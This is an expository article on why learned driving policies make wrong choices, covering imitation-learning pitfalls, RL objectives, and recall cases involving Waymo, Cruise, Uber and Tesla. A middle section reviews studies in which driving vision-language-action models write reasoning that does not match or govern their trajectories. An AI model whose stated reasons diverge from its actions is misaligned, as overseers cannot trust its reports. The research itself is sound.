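A policy can also match the recordings for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, because the light stays off until the car brakes. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to look for pedestrians instead, and it drives better even though it has less information.

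De Haan and colleagues used the brake light only as an illustration. Their experiments used a hill-climbing car, a one-legged simulated robot and three Atari games. One learner got the ordinary input, and a second also got the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The second learner needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the first, or never did. In Pong, it predicted held-out demonstrations better than the first learner but played worse.

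*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports results from an earlier driving study set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that could see the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that could not, but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. The collision counts varied a lot, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

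A policy that learns from human driving can easily pick up a bad rule. Suppose a driver waits 40 seconds behind a stopped van, staying put for the first 399 tenths of a second and pulling out in the 400th. A policy with the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" agrees with the driver 99.75% of the time but never leaves. Researchers call this the inertia problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the general form, in which a policy repeats its previous action.

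To find out which subset of a network's inputs held the true causes, De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset, then let it act in the game or asked an expert. This worked in most of their simple tasks, but they did not try it on realistic driving. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each known case has so far needed either its own fix or an expert on call, as in DAgger, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. Researchers also disagree about the diagnosis, since some attribute the same symptoms to drift into unfamiliar situations.

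### What Waymo added to imitation

Bansal and colleagues trained a driving network on about 60 days of continuous driving. The network received a simplified overhead drawing of the scene, so it did not have to learn perception. With imitation alone, it still got stuck behind, or hit, a car parked on a narrow street. They also warn that a network given its own past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down, in which case it would never stop.

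To prevent this, they hid the past motion in half of the training examples. To counter drift, they altered some recordings by moving the car up to half a metre along each axis and turning it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to where the human had gone. Some of these paths hit objects or left the road, so they added penalties for both. They also switched off the imitation score in a random half of the examples to give the penalties more influence.

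The final version of the model collided in 10% of 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, while each simpler version collided in about half. In 20 simulations that started away from the lane centre, the final version recovered every time and the basic imitation model never did. But the basic model's predictions matched recorded human driving more closely, so a comparison based only on recordings would have favoured the model that drove worse in the simulations.

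Bansal and colleagues did without reinforcement learning. Another Waymo team, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added it, training a policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the discounted reward that the car earns in simulation. The second is high when the policy gives a high probability to what the human did. The number λ sets how much imitation counts, and the researchers chose it by trial. They subtracted points from the reward when the car came within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and relied on imitation for everything else about good driving.

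They used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and a classifier that rated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss. A failure was a collision or a departure from the road. These are the results after training on the hardest 10% of segments:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered relative to human |
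|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's headline result is that the combined method had 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation (which lets the policy drive in simulation during training) on the hardest 1% of segments. It had 55% fewer than behaviour cloning. Over all segments, the combined method did no better than closed-loop imitation, and perhaps slightly worse.

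The policy also covered a tenth less distance than behaviour cloning. The reward did not include progress, so training produced a policy that made less progress in exchange for more clearance, and nobody had decided how much progress that clearance was worth. When the researchers added a small reward for progress, the car covered much more distance with little loss of safety.

The kinds of failure changed too. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, closed-loop imitation clipped something with the side of the car 16 times, and the combined method did so 8 times. But the combined method had 7 collisions from straying into another lane, while closed-loop imitation had none. Another 15 of the combined method's failures happened because the other vehicles in the simulator replayed their recorded motion and could not react to a car that behaved differently, so some of the failures may be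 due more to the simulator than to the policy.

### Driving models that write

Many newer models start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on text and images from the internet. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training. Engineers first fine-tune the model to imitate human driving, using examples with written annotations. They then use reinforcement learning to reward results such as a trajectory close to the human's. The resulting vision-language-action model takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory, often after writing a line or more of reasoning.

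Reinforcement learning, like testing, can be open-loop or closed-loop (*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, 2026). Open-loop training replays recordings, so the model never encounters the situations its own errors would lead to.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses closed-loop tests to compare open-loop and closed-loop training. It reports how often a car gets past a point of conflict without a collision or other event that ends the run. One model, AutoVLA, did so in 60% of the target scenarios before this extra training, 23% after open-loop training, and 79% after two rounds of closed-loop training. The figures for another model, ReCogDrive, were 15%, 43% and 86%. Closed-loop training therefore helped both models, while open-loop training helped ReCogDrive but badly hurt AutoVLA. A third model,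 LAW, initially had no incidents in the ordinary comparison scenarios, but this was because it covered only 4% of the distance, and a parked car would get the same score.

### Why a fix in one place changes another

The parameters that determine how a neural network passes a van also affect how it follows a bus or crosses a junction, so any training step that changes one behaviour can change the others. Training preserves the old behaviour only as far as that behaviour still helps the network fit the training data or get reward.

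*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel* paired each target scenario with a control scenario to catch side effects. AutoVLA improved on the targets, but its progress in the controls fell from 95% to 92%, while ReCogDrive's rose from 75% to 95%. The engineers could not have predicted either change from the target scores alone. A similar side effect appeared in ChauffeurNet, where the version that was best at steering around parked cars was also too aggressive in passing slow-moving ones, and grazed the left edge of the road in two of 20 tests. A version that did worse with parked cars handled those two tests better.

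Training a model to drive can also make it worse at tasks it could do before. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 7,285 questions about what causes a car to behave as it does. For a car approaching a green light with a pedestrian on the pavement and a van parked at the side, a model should identify the light as relevant now, the pedestrian as relevant if they step into the road, and the van as irrelevant. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models they were built from. The researchers attribute the size of the drop to how each model was trained after imitation, including what its reward contained. However, a lower score does not prove worse driving, since the researchers found no correlation across models between the answers and the accuracy of the trajectories.

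Splitting the system into modules doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a prediction module overstates the risk of a collision by a factor of ten, and the planner passes a van only if the predicted risk is below one in 100,000. In reality the car accepts one in a million, and the engineers are happy with how it drives. Then somebody retrains the prediction module and it becomes accurate. Nobody has touched the planner, every test of the prediction module shows an improvement, and the car now accepts ten times as much risk. (The numbers are invented, but an update to prediction did lie behind the failures at school buses that led to Waymo's recall.)

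### What the parameters do not reveal

Engineers can print out every parameter in a network, but no single parameter sets how much worse a collision is than a second of delay. If the network has such a ratio at all, it is spread over a vast number of parameters that also do other jobs. A written objective applies the same ratio on every street, whereas a network trained by imitation only has to reproduce what drivers did. If the drivers behind white vans in the training data happened to be more patient than those behind blue ones, the network could learn to require a four-second gap behind a white van and a two-second gap behind a blue one.

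Like the attention measurements described earlier, other tools for looking inside networks do not show how much risk a car will accept. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) breaks a policy's internal activity into concepts such as pavement or oncoming cars, locates the part of the image behind each one, and measures how much of the total falls on things like sky and buildings. A language model uses this measurement, together with signs of uncertain or unsteady control, to design new training scenarios. Looking inside is useful because two crashes can get the same score when one policy detected the other car too late and another accelerated too confidently, and each policy needs different training. But to find out how large a gap a policy requires, engineers still have to vary the gap in a simulator and watch when the car goes, then repeat this on other streets, because the answer may not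 carry over.

### Do written reasons predict the driving?

If a driving model writes down its reasons for acting, reading them might be a quicker way to find mistakes it learned from data. Relying on them requires checking whether they match the driving and whether they affect it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that in some designs the text and the trajectory come from the same visual features, and the trajectory does not depend on the text.

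*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* examines four models, using scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right and checking whether its trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its words in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, slightly below chance. Some of these mismatches may come from the measurement. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which is about checking reasons against trajectories while the car is driving, notes that the words usually refer to the scene, while the trajectory is a list of raw positions. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still finish to the right of where it began. Bends seem unlikely to explain all 84 of Alpamayo-1.5's mismatches.

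The researchers then rewrote the reasons and had each model produce a new trajectory from the altered text. For AutoVLA and another model, ORION, changing the meaning moved the trajectory only about 3% as much as blanking out the cameras did, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it about 16% as much. AutoVLA's words therefore predict which way it will go but have little effect on it. Changing the meaning had a larger effect on Alpamayo-1.5, at 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras.

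In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) swapped the text while models drove in the CARLA simulator. The stated intentions of one model, ORION, usually matched its speed. When the researchers inserted a passage that had accompanied braking, ORION planned to travel a shorter distance in 82% of steps. Shuffling the passage's words into nonsense had the same effect, and replacing the whole passage with repetitions of the word "depicts" nearly doubled it.

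Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead left it 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds. On another route, it kept describing nonexistent speed bumps and animals and failed to finish in all four attempts, but when given text instructing it to accelerate, it finished every time. The researchers caution that Alpamayo was trained on real camera footage, so it may rely on text more heavily in a simulator than on a road. They attribute the link between text and driving to reinforcement learning, and found it three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1. But they note that version 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the cause is hard to isolate.

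Reinforcement learning does not reliably improve the reasons a model gives for its driving. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes, and found that trajectories often got closer to the human's while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with an added reward for reasoning steps that fit the scene, each other and the trajectory. This model responded 1.6 times as well to artificially altered scenes as a leading existing model. They also show that such a reward is not enough, because a model can write a perfectly consistent account and still compute its trajectory some other way.

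Even a reason that is both accurate and effective would leave out the tradeoff. "Nudge left to pass the stopped van" could equally describe a car that waited for a gap with ten seconds to spare or one that went with half a second.

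## Real cases in which a driving policy chose wrongly

When an American company decides that its driverless cars have a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA and describes the defect in its own words. Recalled robotaxis rarely have to go to a garage, because the company owns them and can send them new software. NHTSA can also open its own investigation, which usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves on to an engineering analysis if the problem looks serious. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates selected accidents to find their probable cause but cannot order a recall.

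The recall form has a space for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in its 2025 and 2026 reports on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, but gave a sentence or two about causes elsewhere on the form. Outsiders therefore know roughly which decision was wrong in each case, but not which weights or training data led to it.

In most of the documented cases, the car moved when it should have stayed where it was. This does not prove that driving policies usually err in that direction, because companies file recalls for safety defects, and a car that waits ten minutes behind a van annoys people but has no obvious safety defect.

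### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and along its whole left side while students were getting off on the right. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

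Waymo gave its explanation on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

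The cars were stopping for the buses, so perception does not seem to have been the main problem. The new predictions wrongly indicated that a car was blocking someone, and the policy then prioritised getting out of the way over staying still. The policy already contained this bad tradeoff before August, but it did not produce this behaviour until the prediction error exposed it.

Waymo fixed this by changing the tradeoff, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. This was probably better than only correcting the predictions, because the next change to prediction could have brought the problem back.

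Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

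Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, called the recall voluntary and said the company would keep analysing its cars' performance and making fixes, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The school district in Austin, Texas, complained in a letter that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The letter, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, described a car that passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

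BGR reported that the district listed at least five violations after Waymo's assurance of a fix. Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of those cars may have been running the old software, but that can't explain what happened in January.

### A wrong answer from a remote agent

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and the car behind followed it.

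This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet give a probable cause. Six vehicles passed the bus without a crash, and people were driving five of them.

The most obvious error was the human agent's wrong answer to a question that had a correct one. But that answer affected the car only because the software's uncertainty about the bus triggered a request for help, and the software then accepted the reply, even though Waymo says its automated driving system can reject an agent's advice.

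An agent's wrong "No" can send the car past a child who is crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" makes the car wait a little longer. A policy could account for this by requiring a second agent to confirm a "No" before the car moves, but that would add delay and require more staff. Whether to release the car on one person's answer is therefore also a tradeoff, even though it is outside the trajectory planner.

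NTSB also listed an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents in its investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the new software.

A majority of the incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate per mile had dropped a lot, because the later period was longer and the fleet grew. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished installing the fix, and nearly a year passed between then and the recall query. The dates do show that Waymo cars kept passing school buses after the fix, and the recall query is supposed to find out why. The old preference for clearing the road might have survived in some situations, or the later incidents might have other causes, such as the wrong answer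 in Austin.

### How fast to drive near a school

A policy can also choose a speed too high for the car to stop in time when someone enters the road unexpectedly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to Waymo, the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the time of day, the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles.

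Waymo replied in a public statement that the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

If those figures are right, perception and braking worked well. But Waymo's comparison concerns what happened after the child appeared, while NHTSA is asking about the speed beforehand. The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, so small differences matter. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that had been doing just under 16 mph:

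$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9$$

This calculation is rough, and the right speed is easy to pick after the event. It also doesn't show that 15 mph is the right speed near every school, since a child might run out a metre closer next time. Someone has to decide how much the car should slow down when parked vehicles block its view, and that choice affects thousands of journeys on which no child appears.

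### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that was potentially impassable. The recall covered 3,791 cars. It is the clearest example of a choice error in Waymo's filings, because the company states that the car had detected the hazard. Some uncertainty about perception remains, because "potentially" does not specify how deep the software estimated the water to be.

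Waymo did not explain why the car slowed without stopping. Slowing may have been a compromise between stopping and continuing at speed, because a driver behind may not react in time to a car that stops on a fast road. Slowing down is a good response to a puddle, but a car that slowly enters water too deep to cross can still lose control, and it also holds up the traffic behind it.

On the day of the incident, Waymo started using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of floods on fast roads. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* called this a software update, but in the filing Waymo classed the restrictions as an interim remedy and wrote that it was still developing the final one. The restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flood but don't change what it would do in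 one.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026, and the company changed something after each group of incidents:

| Dates | Entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, filed a recall and updated its software |
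| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated its software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped all freeway driving and filed another recall |

The first 13 entries led to recall 26E035. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the six cars in Phoenix in April did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones planned in advance. That was either a perception error or a failure to give the cars information that somebody already had.

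In May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first mistake is a bad tradeoff and the second is a perception error, but the explanation doesn't show how many of the cars made each one. Waymo also did not name the other hazards. A car might, for instance, have moved over to avoid slow traffic and treated the cones as the lesser problem.

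Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that a Waymo car carrying a couple in San Francisco sped through a construction zone in May while police chased it. For road workers, it makes little difference whether the car failed to detect the cones or gave them too little weight.

The remedy addressed both possibilities. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also gave remote agents more ways to help a car that had already entered. All 3,871 affected cars had the new software by 29 June. Waymo said it had "identified an area of improvement" around freeway construction zones (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). A spokesperson stressed that the company had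 restricted freeway driving voluntarily and told regulators itself (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*).

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that such episodes call into question how well Waymo validates its quick fixes. He also asked whether the trouble might be an unexpected drawback of moving to end-to-end machine learning. The question is reasonable, because retraining a network to change one behaviour can alter others, but Waymo's filings do not describe the system in enough detail to answer it. In the school bus case, at least, the fault Waymo described could occur in a fully modular system.

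The autumn incidents strengthened Koopman's criticism. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the new filing, recall 26E086, which lists eight entries into closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing, quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that they were on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

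The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from all freeways there starting 11 November. It called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest entries came after earlier restrictions and corrections. The order stays in force until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

Another incident that week contributed to the order. The California Highway Patrol sometimes slows a freeway with a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. A Waymo car tried to pass anyway. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, Rivers wrote.

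Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalled being confused by a traffic break after moving to California, but staying behind the patrol car out of common sense. Hogan explains the Waymo incident by saying that driving is partly social behaviour and that software cannot always interpret a new situation. This kind of error is awkward to classify. A car's sensors can register a patrol car's position, speed and flashing lights perfectly while the software treats it as a slow vehicle to overtake. The software has failed to interpret the weaving, which is a different problem from detecting an object or weighing delay against risk.

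Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country on 18 November and filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 cars, the next day. Waymo said, in a phrase Wilkins quoted, that the cars were "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again describes both a perception error and a choice error. It reported no collisions or injuries. A spokesperson called the recall a standard step in refining the technology as it expands to more complex environments, and said the data confirm that Waymo is making roads safer. That may be true of Waymo's overall crash record, but road crews could still be at risk when a car enters a closed lane. Waymo had no final fix at the time of the recall and kept the cars off freeways as an interim measure.

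### An officer out of sight

On the same day, 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall, this one for how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers described the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished repairing the cars with an update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

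A human driver whom an officer has told to stop will stay stopped when a lorry comes between them, because the driver remembers the instruction and assumes it still applies. The published accounts don't make clear whether Waymo's software discarded the instruction when the officer went out of view or kept it and gave it too little weight. Discarding it would be closer to a perception error, since a record of the scene should include things that are temporarily hidden, while giving it too little weight would be a choice error.

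Engineers have to decide how long a car should obey a traffic officer's signal to stop. If the signal expires after two seconds without a view of the officer, the car will sometimes drive into cross traffic, but if it never expires, the car will keep waiting after the officer has left. A cautious policy would require new evidence, such as another signal from the officer or a working traffic light, before the car moves again.

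### Cars that would not go

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the street, some long enough to add to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained afterwards that it designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars did this at more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars that could have gone waited for an answer.

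The confirmation rule was a tradeoff in favour of caution. Waymo said it had adopted the rule early in its deployment and was now revising it to suit the size of its fleet. It planned to give cars information about power cuts so that they could drive through dark junctions more decisively.

How long the rule delayed cars depended on how many used it at the same time. If 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a question, they can answer 140 questions a minute. If 300 cars each ask one question every ten minutes, they ask 30 a minute and no car waits long. If a power cut makes each car ask once a minute, the queue grows by 160 questions every minute. (The figures are invented, apart from the 70 agents, which is roughly the number Waymo later reported for its whole fleet.) A test of one car at one dark light would not reveal this queue, because the car would pause only briefly and the pause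 would seem sensible.

The agents may have made no mistake, and adding more of them would only raise the number of questions the system could handle at once. A car that relies on outside help also needs a reasonable plan for when that help is late. Stopping in the lane is safe for a few seconds but becomes a worse choice as fire engines and buses queue behind the car.

### A car that pulled over with a person underneath

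On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car, run by a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some kinds of collision. This is often sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and San Francisco officials had complained for months about Cruise cars blocking streets. After a serious collision, the car was supposed to stay where it was, so the policy depended on classifying the collision correctly.

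Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and had lost track of the woman. Her legs were visible to one side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them during the pullover but did not identify them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

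The perception system failed first, but the policy allowed that error to have terrible consequences by letting the car move while the location of a person it had just hit was unknown. Waiting for someone to look would have caused some congestion. As with Waymo's school bus problem, engineers had designed the car to get out of other people's way, and it did so at the wrong moment.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and changed it so that a car would stay stopped after a similar crash. In its filing, the company estimated that a comparable collision that risked serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company could easily complete its own test driving without encountering an event that rare.

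People at Cruise then made errors of their own. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise, blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and found that staff had relied on a video to inform officials without pointing out what it showed. Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

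### Uber's one-second delay

The best-documented choice error in the field is also one of the oldest. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car was driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel. NTSB published its final report in November 2019, with a record of what the software did:

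| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changed several times between vehicle, other and bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software identified a bicycle fully in the car's path and a collision as likely |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | The software deliberately held back from braking hard or swerving |
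| 0.2 | The car began to slow gradually and sounded an alert |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The software made a perception error by never classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian. It also made a prediction error. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it had little basis for predicting that she would continue across the road. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks.

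Uber chose the one-second pause because its software often raised false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for nothing is unpleasant for its passengers and dangerous for the driver behind. The pause, which Uber called "action suppression", gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over. The company had told the NTSB earlier that it kept emergency braking switched off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". In effect, Uber set a driving objective that reduced the harm from false alarms but delayed the response to real hazards.

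A further rule made this worse. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If it couldn't, the car slowed gently and alerted the operator. The rule treated every collision as equally bad, although a pedestrian is far more likely to survive being hit at 20 mph than at 40. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, at 7 metres per second squared and with no lag, it would have reached Herzberg at under 20 mph.

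The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators. The human error and the design error were linked, because the pause relied on a person who had spent many uneventful hours in the car to act within a second. The Volvo had its own automatic braking, but Uber disabled it while the self-driving software was in control. Uber told the NTSB that it had since removed the pause and changed the software to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

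### Tesla and the red lights

With Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a human driver is supposed to correct the policy's mistakes, which makes those mistakes harder to count. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million Tesla cars after gathering 58 reports of traffic violations with the software in use. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars ran red lights, and others entered lanes for oncoming traffic or turned from the wrong lane.

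By December, NHTSA had about 80 reports, and it sent Tesla a long list of questions. Tesla asked for more time, saying it still had more than 8,000 records to review by hand. NHTSA moved the main deadline from 19 January to 23 February 2026. The inquiry was still preliminary then, and the agency had not found a defect.

Tesla generally holds that its customers must supervise the software at all times and remain responsible for the car. By that standard, a driver who let the car run a red light made an error, but the software erred first. The software makes the same mistake when an alert driver brakes in time, though that mistake may go unreported.

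The complaints contain a few clues about what kind of mistake it was. Some owners reported that the car did not stay stopped for the whole red light. Others reported that the screen inside the car showed the wrong colour for the light, which suggests a perception error. If the screen correctly showed red while the car drove on, a choice error would be more likely, though the display might not use the same information as the network that drives the car. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had taken action to fix the problem there. A fault that recurs at one junction could come from an unusual arrangement of lights or lanes, and a fix for that junction might not help at others with a similar layout.

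## Why the ways of driving wrongly cannot all be listed

Waymo learned that its cars would wrongly drive past school buses only after some of them had done so. It would be far better to list every way a policy can drive wrongly and test for each one before release, but three problems prevent this. Traffic features combine into more situations than anyone can test, the same manoeuvre can be right in one situation and wrong in another, and nobody has a complete list of the features that make situations differ. Engineers can get around much of the first problem, although it looks like the worst.

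### Thirty billion versions of one street

Suppose engineers describe the street with the stopped van by 15 features, such as the weather, the width of the lane and the speed of the oncoming car, and allow five values for each. The number of different scenes is

$$5^{15} \approx 30.5\text{ billion}$$

At one test a second, running them all would take about 970 years.

People who test ordinary software have the same problem. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes studies in which most software failures depended on one or two factors, and progressively fewer depended on three or more. For one web server, LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* attributes about 40% of failures to a single value and almost 90% to three or fewer. If a program fails whenever the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2, any test that meets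 both conditions will reveal the fault, whatever the other values are. Engineers can therefore use a covering array, a set of tests in which every pair of values occurs together at least once.

Any two of the 15 features have 25 combinations of values, so the engineers need at least 25 tests to cover them. A standard construction covers the combinations for every pair of features in 45 tests, which would take 45 seconds.

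Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions. Suppose the car pulls out wrongly only when the sun is low, a cyclist is behind it and the van's hazard lights are off. The 45 tests will include each pair of these conditions, but perhaps never all three at once. There are 56,875 possible triples of values, and 45 tests can contain at most 20,475 of them, so at least 64% are never tested.

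NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six values, and its *Combinatorial testing* reports that nobody has found a failure that needed more than six values to trigger it. Covering every combination of six values for this street would take at least 15,625 tests and no more than 300,000. At one test a second, 300,000 tests would take three and a half days. If NIST's pattern held for driving, the 30 billion combinations would be little more than a nuisance.

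### Why the shortcut may fail for cars

*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, notes that covering arrays depend on the assumption that most failures involve only a few factors. But the number of factors depends on how someone describes the failure. In the Cruise case, a human driver had to hit a pedestrian, she had to land in front of a driverless car, and that car had to hit her and lose track of her, which makes at least four conditions. If the engineers had included "person under the car" as a feature, one condition would have been enough. Covering arrays therefore work best for people who already know which features matter.

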